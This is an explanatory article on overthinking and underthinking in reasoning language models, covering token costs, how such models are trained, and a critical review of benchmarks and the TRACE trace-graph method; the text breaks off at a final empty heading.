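# Overthinking in reasoning models: causes, measurement and utility-based definitions

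## Reasoning models and what is meant by overthinking

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long stretch of working before it answers. Overthinking is the tendency of these models to write far more working than a question needs. The working is usually worthwhile on hard mathematics or programming problems, but it can be absurdly long for easy questions.

*Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) includes a response from DeepSeek-R1-Preview, an early reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to a question asking for the sum of 2 and 3. The model first remarks on what addition is, then counts two apples and three more apples to get five. This first solution takes 158 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model then counts fingers, moves along a number line, adds the numbers in the opposite order, and replaces the apples with oranges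 and bananas. After eleven solutions and 936 tokens, its answer is still 5. The text a model writes between receiving a question and giving its final answer is called its reasoning trace.

### Tokens, modes and cost

Language models read and write in tokens. "Hello, world!" is four tokens in the tokenizer that OpenAI's recent models use. A model generates its output one token at a time, and each token requires another round of computation, so a longer trace takes longer to generate.

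It also means a larger bill. OpenAI hides the raw trace from developers but charges for it as output, according to its developer guide, *Reasoning models*. One query can use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of these hidden tokens. In a post on the company's forum, *Discrepancy in Token Counts*, a user found that asking only for "hello world" used 192 reasoning tokens. Another forum thread, *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, gives a more typical example, in which 3,000 reasoning tokens and a 300-token answer count as about 3,300 output tokens. At $50 per million output tokens, the standard rate for GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's *Pricing*, that output costs 16.5 cents, including 15 cents for the hidden reasoning. Input costs a fifth as much, at $10 per million tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page shows the same ratio, with input at $8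 and output at $40.

Writing out intermediate steps is called chain of thought. It began as a prompting technique around 2022, when researchers found that ordinary language models did better on multi-step problems when prompted to write out their steps first. Reasoning models do this without being prompted to, and at much greater length.

Together AI's *Reasoning*, a guide from a company that hosts other developers' models, distinguishes reasoning-only models, which always produce a reasoning trace, from hybrid models, which let the user turn it off. A hybrid model can therefore answer in a thinking mode, with a long reasoning trace, or in a non-thinking mode, without one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* instead has effort settings from "low" to "max", with no "none" option. OpenAI notes that a higher setting doesn't change the price per token but can increase the number of tokens, and so the total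 cost.

Hybrid models let researchers compare thinking and non-thinking modes while keeping everything else the same. Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues (2025) made such comparisons with Alibaba's Qwen3 models in *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts*. They found that on simple queries, such as 7+2 or the date 1,000 days from today, thinking models took five to twenty times as long as non-thinking ones, with little or no gain in accuracy.

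Non-thinking mode removes the separate trace, but the model can still show some working in its answer. Comparisons of thinking and non-thinking modes are therefore between more working and less. On the hard problems in *OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025), the largest Qwen3 model averaged about 1,500 tokens with thinking off and about 12,000 with thinking on.

### How developers make a reasoning model

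Reinforcement learning, the method behind the best-known reasoning models, needs problems whose answers a program can check, such as an equation with a known solution or code that must pass tests. The model makes many attempts at each problem, the program marks each final answer right or wrong, and training then makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Nobody has to demonstrate the reasoning. In the simplest version, the mark depends only on the final answer, so a correct answer gets the same mark whether the trace leading to it is forty words long or four thousand.

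The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu et al., 2026) traces the standard training method to DeepSeek-R1. The model's developers found that reinforcement learning alone was slow and produced reasoning traces that had little structure and mixed languages. They fixed these problems by first using supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate worked examples. Most developers now combine the two stages.

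Distillation is a cheaper way to produce a reasoning model. A developer collects traces from a strong reasoning model and trains another model, usually a smaller one, to reproduce them. DeepSeek made its R1-Distill models this way, starting from existing Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. The smaller model learns to imitate the whole trace, including any redundant checks. Studies of overthinking very often use Qwen3 and the R1-Distill models, largely because anyone can download them and read their full traces.

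### Waste, harm and cause

The word "overthinking" conflates three questions: whether the extra text is wasted, whether it makes answers worse, and what produces it. Each requires different evidence, so a study that answers one may provide no evidence about the others.

Waste is the easiest form of overthinking to show. Aggarwal and colleagues gave a range of models simple questions, such as the length in centimetres of a steel rod one metre long. Every thinking model averaged at least 100 tokens of reasoning per question, most averaged more than 1,300, and Mistral's Magistral-Small averaged 3,303. Qwen3-8B scored 98.1% with thinking on, using nearly 1,600 tokens per question, and 95.9% with it off. But the questions were chosen to be easy. For most of the set, Aggarwal and colleagues kept a question only if another model, Llama-4-Maverick, had answered it correctly in all eight attempts,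 which left almost no room for thinking to improve accuracy. The results show that these models use many tokens where there is little to gain, but not how much of their reasoning is wasted in ordinary use.

Calling text wasted also relies partly on hindsight. A second calculation that agrees with the first changes nothing in that response, but the habit of recalculating may catch a mistake in the next one. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) measures from the first sentence by which a trace contains a verifiably correct answer, but sensibly does not assume that everything afterwards is redundant.

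A model that keeps reasoning after reaching a correct answer may still finish with a correct answer, or it may talk itself into a wrong one. *Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) calls the first case verbose overthinking, which is only wasteful, and the second harmful overthinking. In its experiments, most of them on questions about images, common methods for stopping a model early cut verbose overthinking by up to half but did not reduce harmful overthinking. These methods can therefore save a developer considerable money without making the model more reliable. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) also scores surplus length and lost accuracy separately, and treats the relation between them as a question to investigate.

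Zhang and colleagues name two "primary drivers" of overthinking: over-verification (repeatedly checking an answer) and over-exploration (continuing to search for alternatives), both after the point where they improve the answer. The word "drivers" can mislead, because these terms describe what the surplus text consists of rather than why a model writes it. Candidate explanations for why models write it are of quite different types, and some concern the model's internal workings. Hu and colleagues discuss evidence that long traces arise when a model's quick initial answer conflicts with its later reasoning, and evidence that models carry an internal signal of whether an answer is right but fail to use it to stop.

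Other explanations concern training. Hu and colleagues describe work by Liwei Kang and others on reflection, the passages in which a model goes back over its own answer. Reflection rarely changed the final answer when the model was answering questions, but including reflective passages in the training data made the model's first attempt more accurate. If this holds generally, training that improves a model can also give it a habit that is almost useless in any given response.

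Zhang and colleagues state two definitions of overthinking that are in current use. Under the length-based definition, a model overthinks when it produces extra reasoning tokens that do not improve performance, judged over a whole response. Under the utility-based definition, which they prefer, a model overthinks when it continues reasoning after its marginal return, the change in performance per added unit of reasoning, has fallen below a set threshold. OpenAI similarly advises developers to start at medium effort and increase it if the gain in quality justifies the time and tokens. Both definitions can cover waste, as well as harm where extra reasoning lowers performance, but neither specifies what causes overthinking.

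### Underthinking

Shorter traces are not necessarily better, because models also make the opposite error, which researchers call underthinking. They use the word for two behaviours that produce very different traces.

One meaning of underthinking is stopping too soon. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term only for reasoning that is abnormally short or missing when the problem requires it. The hard half of the benchmark by Aggarwal and colleagues, which consists of puzzles, algorithmic tasks and competition mathematics, gives an idea of how much this can lower accuracy. Qwen3-8B scored 14.0% there with thinking off and 47.7% with it on, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 went from 32.1% to 58.3%. These results probably overstate the benefit of thinking somewhat, because the benchmark included a type of task only if Qwen3-1.7B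 with thinking beat the much larger Qwen3-235B without it by more than ten points. Still, the gains for models that were not used to select the tasks are too large for the selection to explain fully.

The other behaviour is switching too early, and it produces long traces. In *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) define underthinking as abandoning promising lines of reasoning too early. In their main example, QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model in the Qwen family, was given a pair of equations. Within the first 411 tokens it identified the equations as ellipses and found an approach that would have led to the right answer. It dropped the approach, went through two dozen others over roughly 7,270 tokens, and finished with a guess. Across the study, the reasoning models used 225% more tokens in wrong answers than in right ones, and switched between lines of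 reasoning 418% more often.

Those figures alone do not establish that switching causes errors. Hard problems lead to longer traces and more mistakes whatever the model does, and a model that cannot find a solution will try many approaches. Wang and colleagues therefore gave two other models the correct answer and asked them whether each abandoned line of reasoning could lead to it. More than 70% of wrong responses contained at least one line judged able to do so. These judgments are imperfect, since they agreed with known results about 82% of the time and models given the answer may overrate an unfinished argument. More persuasively, when Wang and colleagues lowered the probability of words that introduce a change of approach, such as "alternatively", accuracy rose without retraining. That is hard to explain if switching is merely a symptom of difficulty.

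*SmartSwitch* (2025) treats switching between lines of reasoning as a core part of how these models escape dead ends, and criticises only hasty switches. The problem persists in later models. *SteadyThought* (October 2026) again finds models that reach a reliable line early but keep switching, and it criticises earlier remedies for suppressing switches indiscriminately.

A trace with a good idea near the start and thousands of tokens after it might show overthinking or underthinking, depending largely on whether the idea had already yielded the answer. If it had, and the model went on to a wrong one, Caldarella and colleagues would record harmful overthinking. If the idea still needed development, Wang and colleagues would record underthinking. The boundary is not clear-cut, since Hu and colleagues list writing many candidate solutions, without pursuing a promising one far enough, among the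 patterns of overthinking. A token count cannot distinguish cases where the model should have stopped from cases where it should have persisted with an idea.

Aggarwal and colleagues treat overthinking and underthinking as two sides of one problem and score models on both at once. Their score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on hard questions and a version of accuracy on easy questions that falls as the model uses more tokens, so a model that does badly on either half gets a low score overall. Qwen3-235B scored 31.7 out of 100 with thinking off and 23.2 with it on. OpenAI's o3 scored highest of the 33 models they tested in 2025, at 71.1. They also tried several ways of getting models to match their effort to the question, including changing the training reward and using a router to pick the thinking mode for each query. These often improved one half of the benchmark but worsened the other.

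## Comparing models with and without thinking

The simplest evidence of wasted reasoning comes from comparing a long response with a shorter one that reaches the same answer. The shorter response can be the beginning of the long one, the output of a non-reasoning model, or the same model's output with thinking turned off. The choice of comparison strongly affects how much waste a study finds.

### Scoring a response by its first correct answer

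Chen and colleagues, in the 2024 study with the 2+3 example, compared long responses with their own openings. They used another language model to split each response into solutions, meaning stretches that contain an explicit answer. Their outcome efficiency is roughly the share of a response that the model has written by the time it first reaches the right answer, averaged over the $N$ questions in a test:

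$$\text{outcome efficiency}=\frac{1}{N}\left(c_1\frac{f_1}{w_1}+\dots+c_N\frac{f_N}{w_N}\right)$$

For question $i$, $w_i$ is the number of tokens in the whole response, and $f_i$ is the number up to the first correct answer. The factor $c_i$ is 1 if any solution in the response is correct and 0 otherwise. QwQ-32B-Preview answered the 2+3 question with thirteen solutions and 901 tokens. Its first solution was correct and took 39 tokens, so its outcome efficiency is 39/901, or 4.3%.

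Process efficiency allows for the possibility that solving a problem a second way has value even when the answer stays the same. It is the share of tokens that belong to solutions introducing a new strategy, whether or not those solutions are correct. GPT-4o sorted the thirteen solutions into seven strategies, including counting objects, checking by subtraction and converting the numbers to binary. The first solutions to use each strategy contain 323 of the 901 tokens, so process efficiency is 35.8%.

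On ASDiv, a set of primary-school word problems, QwQ-32B-Preview had an average outcome efficiency of 41.9% and DeepSeek-R1 had 45.9%. Both scored higher on the competition problems in MATH500, at 52.3% and 51.0%. Among responses that contained a correct answer, the first solution was correct more than 92% of the time. QwQ-32B-Preview averaged 3.7 solutions on the easier MATH500 problems and 3.0 on the harder ones, although its total token count rose with difficulty.

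Outcome efficiency is an awkward score, though. A model that writes only one solution gets a score equal to its accuracy, so Llama-3.3-70B, an ordinary model, scores 75.4% on MATH500. That is higher than QwQ-32B-Preview's score, even though QwQ-32B-Preview solved 93.0% of the problems. The score also doesn't penalize padding before the first answer, because it counts all of that text as useful. On ASDiv, QwQ-32B-Preview's first solution averaged 287 tokens, while the two ordinary models in the comparison averaged 166 and 213 for their entire responses, so some of the extra text evidently comes before the first answer.

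### The same model in two modes

Ordinary models and reasoning models differ in much more than response length, whereas a hybrid model's two modes share the same weights. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that Qwen3's developers fine-tuned the largest models on examples with and without thinking, and that the smaller models learned both modes from the larger ones. To turn thinking off, the software starts the response with an empty thinking block, and the model has learned to answer directly after it. Non-thinking mode is therefore a second trained behaviour, which could be better or worse than simply deleting the trace.

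The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares Qwen3's thinking mode with other reasoning models and its non-thinking mode with ordinary models, in separate tables. Zhang and colleagues compared the two modes directly before analysing graphs of reasoning with TRACE, the tool they built for that purpose. They tested 14 models on six datasets: ASDiv, date arithmetic, logic puzzles, reading comprehension, finding a fact in a long document, and the short factual questions of SimpleQA. They then added harder arithmetic and date problems. The direct comparison uses only the eight Qwen3 models, which have both modes, because the other six are R1-Distill models, which always think.

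Zhang and colleagues also formalize their length-based definition of overthinking as the difference in total length between a model's thinking and non-thinking responses, counted only on questions it already answers correctly without thinking. Thinking cannot improve a correct answer, so all the extra text on those questions is unnecessary.

These are their results for Qwen3-235B, the largest model they tested. The last column divides the two word counts.

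| Task | Accuracy, thinking off | Accuracy, thinking on | Words, off | Words, on | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASDiv, grade 1 | 97.44% | 100% | 46.5 | 320.0 | 6.9 |
| ASDiv, grade 5 | 76.03% | 90.41% | 127.3 | 701.5 | 5.5 |
| GSM8K | 74.75% | 91.50% | 118.1 | 1,021.7 | 8.7 |
| SimpleQA | 12.75% | 15.00% | 38.8 | 1,089.7 | 28.1 |
| Logic puzzles (easy) | 96.25% | 100% | 423.5 | 907.3 | 2.1 |
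| Dates, level 1 | 95.87% | 99.41% | 71.2 | 261.0 | 3.7 |
| Dates, level 2 | 95.52% | 97.61% | 114.2 | 679.7 | 6.0 |
| Dates, level 3 | 32.24% | 52.54% | 309.2 | 2,485.6 | 8.0 |
| Dates, level 4 | 14.63% | 47.76% | 334.6 | 2,843.8 | 8.5 |
| Dates, level 5 | 8.66% | 45.37% | 323.9 | 3,336.0 | 10.3 |

GSM8K contains grade-school word problems that are harder than those in ASDiv. A level 1 date question asks for the date ten years and one month after February 1068. Level 2 adds days to the interval, and level 3 gives the whole interval in days (3,674, for example). Level 4 doubles that interval, and level 5 triples it.

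The word counts seem to follow the formal definition and leave out questions that the model got wrong without thinking. The length is blank where a model got every answer wrong, and the averages fall on exact halves or thirds where it got only two or three right. If so, the lengths at level 5 describe only the 9% of questions that Qwen3-235B could answer without thinking, and the table doesn't show how many words it used for thinking on the other 91%.

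### The summary against the tables

The results support only a looser version of Zhang and colleagues' claim that thinking takes five to twenty times as long on simple tasks, with little or no gain. The tables report word counts rather than time, and Qwen3-235B used about 2 times as many words with thinking as without on the logic puzzles, but 28 times as many on SimpleQA. Length also varies among thinking models. R1-Distill-Llama-70B used only 121 words on a first-grade problem, including its thinking.

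The gains from thinking are not always small, even on simple questions. Zhang and colleagues call a question simple if a bright middle-school student could solve it. By that definition, fifth-grade ASDiv and GSM8K are both simple, yet thinking added 14 points on ASDiv and 17 on GSM8K. Every Qwen3 model with at least 8 billion parameters gained 12 points or more on both sets. Their conclusion that the benefit mostly disappears above 4 to 8 billion parameters therefore holds for first-grade arithmetic but not for these harder questions.

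They claim that 80% of the extra computation on GSM8K produces no measurable gain, but they give no derivation. The figure can't come directly from the word counts, since under their definition all of the surplus on already-correct questions is waste. They may have divided the two accuracies (74.75/91.50 = 82%), which gives roughly the share of thinking mode's correct answers that the model could also get without thinking. But this share of questions equals a share of computation only if every question takes the same amount of thinking, and harder questions usually take more. The 80% figure is best treated as a rough guess.

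The explanation for the hardest dates is weaker still. The 235-billion-parameter model's accuracy levels off at around 50% on these dates. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the limits of what the model can represent, and call further thinking "pure overthinking". But in their full results, much smaller Qwen3 models did better on the same questions. With thinking on, Qwen3-30B scored between 85% and 90% on levels 3 to 5, and even Qwen3-4B beat the largest model on all three levels. The largest model's accuracy was therefore probably not limited by a lack of capacity.

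### Token limits and repetition

The token limit could distort these comparisons. Zhang and colleagues limited thinking responses to 8,000 tokens, or 16,000 for the more complex date questions. A response that reaches the limit before giving an answer counts as wrong, and its recorded length is shorter than the model would have produced. In *When are likely answers right?* (2026), turning thinking on in Qwen3 without raising the token limit often lowered accuracy on three of six datasets, mostly because the models ran out of tokens before they answered. A low limit can therefore make thinking itself appear harmful.

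The other choice was greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token instead of choosing at random among likely ones. This makes results easier to reproduce. But Qwen's *Quickstart*, the developer's guide to Qwen3, includes the instruction "DO NOT use greedy decoding" for thinking mode, because it can reduce performance and cause endless repetition. The Qwen3-8B model card, as reproduced in NVIDIA's *Qwen3 8B Instruct*, has the same warning. There is no such warning for non-thinking mode, so the problem affects thinking mode more. A model stuck in a loop writes far more text and may never answer, which makes thinking look longer and less useful than it would be in normal use.

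Loops can also occur with the recommended settings. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) tests Qwen3.5-0.8B on four easy school-level questions, using the sampling settings its developers recommend for general use. With thinking on, 75% of the responses hit a limit of 8,192 tokens, and 39% still hit a limit of 32,768. The median response under the higher limit was 21,107 tokens, compared with 513 with thinking off, a ratio of about 41. The lower limit would have reduced that ratio to about 16. The model is tiny, and its developers warn that it is unusually prone to loops, but the result shows how much a length ratio can depend on the token limit.

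How much this matters for Zhang and colleagues' results depends on the task. On first-grade arithmetic, Qwen3-235B got every answer right with thinking on, so no response can have looped until it ran out of tokens, and the sevenfold ratio looks reliable. On the harder dates, where about half the answers were wrong, either problem could account for some of the failures. They do not report how many responses reached the token limit, so we can't tell from their tables.

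### The choice of baseline

When comparing a model with and without thinking, the length of the short response matters as much as the length of the long one. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) examined what models write when thinking is off. They separated the final answer from any text before it and had GPT-5.5 judge whether the earlier text contained an actual step of inference. Human annotators agreed with its judgments 98.8% of the time. With thinking off, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still reasoned visibly in 99.9% of its responses to open-ended questions. Visible reasoning was less common on multiple-choice questions and least common on yes-or-no ones.

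Lei and colleagues then strictly instructed the models to give only the final answer when responding to open-ended questions. Across the five models whose thinking mode could be fully disabled, the share of answer-only responses rose from almost zero to about 40%, and average accuracy fell by about 15 points. Comparisons of thinking and non-thinking modes therefore don't measure the value of the first few lines of working, because models usually write them in both modes.

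Qwen3-235B's score of 74.75% on GSM8K without thinking looks oddly low. Chen and colleagues recorded 92.6% for Llama-3.3-70B, an older and smaller model with no thinking mode, at 220 tokens per question. The prompt, decoding method or grading could explain the difference. If the baseline was unusually weak, the 17-point gain overstates the benefit of thinking, and more of the thinking on GSM8K is wasted than the tables suggest.

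Fan, Han and colleagues (2025), in *CoThink*, used an ordinary instruction-following model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, to measure the least effort a question requires, and compared it with three reasoning models of the same size: DAPO, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and QwQ-32B. All four models correctly answered five problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. On these problems, the ordinary model averaged 770 tokens, while the reasoning models averaged 3,610, 4,774 and 6,067. So a model may write several times more than necessary even on competition problems, if it could solve them briefly.

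But the ordinary model solved only those five of the thirty problems. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B solved them and another sixteen, and both models failed on the remaining nine. A short wrong answer doesn't show how much reasoning a correct one needs, so this baseline can't identify wasted reasoning on 25 of the 30 problems.

Fan and colleagues nevertheless extend the comparison to whole tests. They define token efficiency as accuracy divided by average tokens, and reasoning efficiency as the reasoning model's token efficiency divided by the ordinary model's:

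$$\eta=\frac{Q_R/C_R}{Q_I/C_I}$$

$Q$ is accuracy, $C$ is the average number of tokens, and the subscripts stand for the reasoning and instruction-following models. On GSM8K, QwQ-32B scored 97.5% with 1,602 tokens and the instruction-following model scored 96% with 309, which gives a reasoning efficiency of about 20%. This seems fair for a model that uses five times as many tokens for almost no gain in accuracy. On AIME, QwQ-32B solved 80% of the problems with 13,977 tokens, and the instruction-following model solved 16.7% with 1,077. The formula still gives QwQ-32B only 37%, because it treats accuracy as if it added up across attempts, so that five attempts at 16.7% would match one at 80%. In practice, the instruction-following model would probably keep failing on many of the same problems.

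### Scoring waste and accuracy together

Aggarwal and colleagues avoid some of these difficulties by using separate questions for the two errors. The easy half of OptimalThinkingBench has 1,327 general questions across 72 subjects and 133 easy mathematics problems. The hard half has 550 generated puzzles and 60 competition problems. They counted a general question as easy only if all eight answers to it were correct, so a hard question is unlikely to have passed as easy through lucky guesses. Zhang and colleagues took only one response per question, so their results lack this protection.

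The score on the easy half is the proportion of questions that a model answers correctly with fewer than $t$ thinking tokens, averaged over every threshold $t$ up to 1,000. On a single question, a wrong answer scores 0, and a correct answer that took $T$ thinking tokens scores $1-T/1000$, or 0 if $T$ is 1,000 or more. For example, a correct answer after 200 thinking tokens scores 0.8.

This score can help show whether a model overthinks most questions or only a few, which an average length can hide. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 706 thinking tokens on the easy questions, but it must have used far fewer on most of them and very many on a few, because it scored 71.3 out of 100 with 99.3% of its answers correct. Qwen3-8B scored only 16.3, so its overthinking was much more widespread.

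The benchmark's weakness is that its ranking depends largely on the 1,000-token limit Aggarwal and colleagues chose. Qwen3-235B scored 14.6 on the easy half with thinking on, because its correct answers took 1,632 tokens on average. With a limit of 10,000, it would score at least 82. Its combined score for both halves would then rise from 23 to at least 66, while its score with thinking off would stay at about 32. Neither limit is wrong, but the published ranking is a poor guide for users who care mainly about accuracy. The benchmark also counts only tokens that a model marks as thinking, so working shown in the answer itself does not lower the score.

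Other results from the benchmark suggest that models do not allocate their thinking according to need. Thinking length varied considerably by subject, but models did not gain significantly more accuracy in the subjects where they thought longest. Each irrelevant option added to a multiple-choice question increased thinking by about 42 tokens.

A training experiment gives more direct evidence that much of this text is avoidable. AdaptThink, a method that adds a length term to the training reward, reduced R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's thinking on the easy questions from 1,172 tokens to 211. Accuracy on those questions fell from 91.5% to 90.8%, while accuracy on the hard half rose from 23.6% to 25.4%. The saving was much smaller outside mathematics, at 37%.

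### What a difference in length leaves open

Together, these studies are good evidence that reasoning models, on average, waste a lot of text on questions that are easy for them. The evidence comes from several model families and baselines, and it is strongest where accuracy is already near its maximum, as in first-grade arithmetic.

However, an average difference in length doesn't show which words are wasted. Suppose two traces are each 1,000 words long, and the same model can answer both questions in 100 words without thinking. In one trace, the answer appears after 80 words and the model spends the rest checking it. In the other, the model misreads the question and finds the answer only at the end. Under the length-based definition, both traces have 900 surplus words, although stopping early would only remove checking from the first and would cut off the second before it reached the answer.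 Chen and colleagues' outcome efficiency distinguishes these cases, but calculating it requires already having the correct answer.

It is also unclear whether a model or its operator could know in advance that a question needs no thinking. Fan and colleagues argue that such predictions are inherently unreliable because difficulty emerges only as the model works. Aggarwal and colleagues tried a router that chose Qwen3's thinking or non-thinking mode before the model began to answer. Its average combined score was 46.9, about twice that of either mode alone, but a perfect choice for each half of the benchmark would have scored 61.2.

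That is encouraging, but the test was easy. The router had to distinguish simple questions, such as one about the length of a steel rod, from maze puzzles and competition mathematics, with few questions of intermediate difficulty. Most real questions are harder to sort. Even a router that chooses correctly doesn't determine when the model should stop once it has started thinking.

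## Splitting a reasoning trace into sub-thoughts and a graph

To find the wasted part of a trace, researchers need to know where its answers appear and what the model does after each one. Zhang and colleagues built TRACE (Thought-process Reconstruction and Automated Clustering Engine) to extract this information. TRACE cuts a trace into sub-thoughts, self-contained stretches of text that each propose an answer. It then builds a thought progression graph, with the different answers as nodes and edges that describe how the model moved between them. Finally, it merges the graphs of similar questions to find a model's usual pattern.

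These graphs distinguish traces that have the same word count. A trace that reaches the right answer early and then checks it ten times appears as one node with ten loops, while a trace that gives ten wrong answers before the right one appears as eleven nodes.

### Sampling, splitting and labelling

The traces come from Qwen3-30B, Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-235B and R1-Distill-Llama-70B. Zhang and colleagues used the same greedy decoding and token limits as in their comparison of thinking and non-thinking modes. They left out R1-Distill-Qwen-32B because its reasoning traces were too short. In their data, it averaged 174 words of thinking on level 3 date questions, compared with about 1,000 for R1-Distill-Llama-70B.

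They also left out every model with fewer than 20 billion parameters, arguing that small models can't produce meaningful output on complex tasks. Their own results contradict this. With thinking on, Qwen3-14B answered 88.1% of the level 3 date questions correctly, a higher score than three of the four models they chose. Including it would have broadened their sample.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, then splits each trace into sub-thoughts. Every sub-thought has to meet three criteria:

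- It is self-contained, so a reader can understand it without relying heavily on the others.
- It is complete, which generally means that it includes an intention, a calculation or other action, and a conclusion.
- It is answer-bearing, meaning that it explicitly proposes an answer to the question.

Gemini searches for phrases that signal a change of direction, such as "wait", "alternatively" and "let me double-check". It is instructed not to treat such a phrase as a sub-thought by itself, and not to separate a plan from its execution or a conclusion from the calculation that produced it.

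Because TRACE requires each sub-thought to produce an answer, an approach that the model abandons before answering gets no sub-thought of its own, and Gemini has to merge it into a neighbouring one. QwQ-32B-Preview's trace about the two ellipses would lose most of its structure this way. TRACE is therefore much better suited to studying overthinking than underthinking.

Gemini gives each sub-thought one of seven labels, which determine how the graph represents it.

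| Label | Meaning | In the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | The first attempt at the question, which may include a plan | An edge from the question to the first answer |
| Verification | Confirms the sub-thought immediately before it and changes nothing | A loop at the same answer |
| Correction | Changes or fixes the sub-thought immediately before it | An edge to the revised answer |
| Backtrack | Abandons the current line and returns to an earlier sub-thought, other than the one immediately before, to take a different path | A dashed curve, with any new answer placed one row higher |
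| Branching out | Tries another method or considers another aspect of the question | Treated as a verification if the answer stays the same and as a correction if it changes |
| Sidetrack | Adds information that isn't part of an alternative approach | A small grey bubble |
| Final | Delivers the final proposed answer | A dashed red circle around that answer |

By these definitions, a check that leads to a change is a correction, so verifications include only the checks that changed nothing. Counting verifications therefore can't show how often checking helps. The count also doesn't separate checks that confirmed a right answer from those that confirmed a wrong one. The labelling instructions in *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) avoid the first problem by treating successful and unsuccessful checks as two outcomes of the same activity.

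### A worked example

One level 3 date question is "What is the time 3674 day after Feb 26, 1068". The answer is 19 March 1078. The ten years from 26 February 1068 to 26 February 1078 contain three leap days, so they last 3,653 days, and the remaining 21 days lead to 19 March.

The following trace is an invented example, much shorter than a real one.

| | What the model writes | Date proposed | Label |
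|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ten years is 3,650 days, which leaves 24 days after 26 February 1078. | 22 March 1078 | Initial |
| 2 | That ignores leap days. There is one in 1072 and one in 1076, so only 22 days are left. | 20 March 1078 | Correction |
| 3 | Go back to the original ten-year count and take it year by year. The first year also has a leap day, 29 February 1068, so 21 days are left. | 19 March 1078 | Backtrack |
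| 4 | 3,653 plus 21 is 3,674, as required. | 19 March 1078 | Verification |
| 5 | February 1078 has two days left after the 26th, and 2 plus 19 is 21. | 19 March 1078 | Verification |
| 6 | The answer is 19 March 1078. | 19 March 1078 | Final |

The root node at (0,0) represents the question. An initial edge leads to 22 March at (1,1), and a correction edge leads right to 20 March at (2,1). The model reaches 19 March by backtracking, so that node is on the row above, and a dashed curve marks the backtrack. Two loops at 19 March represent the checks. The 19 March node is red because the answer is correct, and a dashed red circle marks it as the final answer.

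The six sub-thoughts become three answer nodes. The two loops are over-verification in this response because they don't affect its answer. The earlier moves are useful, since stopping after either of the first two sub-thoughts would have produced a wrong date. The graph doesn't show how long each sub-thought is, so a loop could represent ten words or a thousand. Estimating how much text over-verification adds requires going back to the response itself.

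The treatment of branching out also blurs the distinction between checking and exploring. Suppose the model had used a different method in sub-thought 5, such as converting both dates to day numbers, and got the same date. Gemini should then label the sub-thought as branching out, but the graph would still show a loop. Similarly, QwQ-32B-Preview's thirteen solutions to 2+3 would all collapse into one node, despite their different strategies. Such a trace shows over-exploration if exploring means trying new methods, but over-verification if it means finding new answers, as it does in TRACE's graphs.

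### Merging many graphs

One graph describes one response, which may be unusual, so TRACE groups graphs by question type, difficulty and the number of distinct answers in the trace. It then aligns the graphs in each group by their coordinates, so that the node at (2,1) combines the answers at that position from every trace in the group, such as 20 March 1078 from the invented example and some other date from a trace about another question.

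In the merged graph, larger nodes represent positions that appear in more traces, and thicker edges represent moves that the models make more often. TRACE removes nodes and edges below a threshold, such as 0.3, and then calculates how often the right answer appears at each remaining node.

This pruning makes the main route easier to see, but it can also hide fairly common backtracking, so a linear merged graph doesn't mean that the individual traces were linear. If the threshold is a share of the group's traces, a model could backtrack at a given point in a quarter of its traces without the merged graph showing it.

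Merging also combines responses to different questions rather than repeated responses to the same one. The result can describe a model's average behaviour on level 3 dates, for example, but not whether the model would take the same route if given the same question again.

### Explorer and Late Landing

Zhang and colleagues found two patterns in traces with at least three distinct answers. They call them Explorer and Late Landing.

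In the Explorer pattern, the right answer may be at almost any node. The model can find it early, continue to other answers, and backtrack repeatedly. Only Qwen3-235B showed this pattern. It overthought mainly through over-exploration, although Zhang and colleagues note that it also checked its answers too often.

In the Late Landing pattern, the early answers are almost always wrong and the right one is usually the last new answer. The model corrects itself along a more linear path and then checks its last answer repeatedly, so the main form of overthinking is over-verification. Qwen3-30B, Qwen3-32B and R1-Distill-Llama-70B showed this pattern.

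The invented trace resembles Late Landing, because the right date, 19 March, is the third of three and two checks follow it. It would resemble Explorer if the model reached 19 March in its second sub-thought and then backtracked to 20 March. The detour would only be wasteful if the model later returned to 19 March, but if it finished on 20 March, it would get the question wrong.

Each node in an Explorer graph is a different answer, so only one node can be right in any single trace. Right answers are spread across nodes only after traces are merged, because some traces reach the right answer early and others reach it late. If a trace has five distinct answers and the second is right, the model proposed three more wrong answers after finding the right one.

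Zhang and colleagues also argue that an answer becomes more credible when a model returns to it after backtracking, as if two independent lines of reasoning had agreed. The comparison is weak because the model can still read the earlier answer while it writes the later reasoning. It could return to that answer because new reasoning supports it, or because the answer is already in the text.

Other studies support some of these findings, particularly that checking is common. *Group Pattern Selection Optimization* (2026) classifies 1,000 traces from seven reasoning models and finds that reflection and verification dominate in most of them, while exploring several solutions is less common. In *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025), exploration declines over the course of a trace and verification increases towards the end, much as in Late Landing.

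Where the checks occur may depend on the task, though. *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems* (2026) also identifies ineffective self-verification as the main form of overthinking, but finds that models seldom write much after reaching the correct answer. Most of the checking on those problems evidently comes before the correct answer, whereas Late Landing locates the excess at the end of the trace.

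### How far to trust the labels

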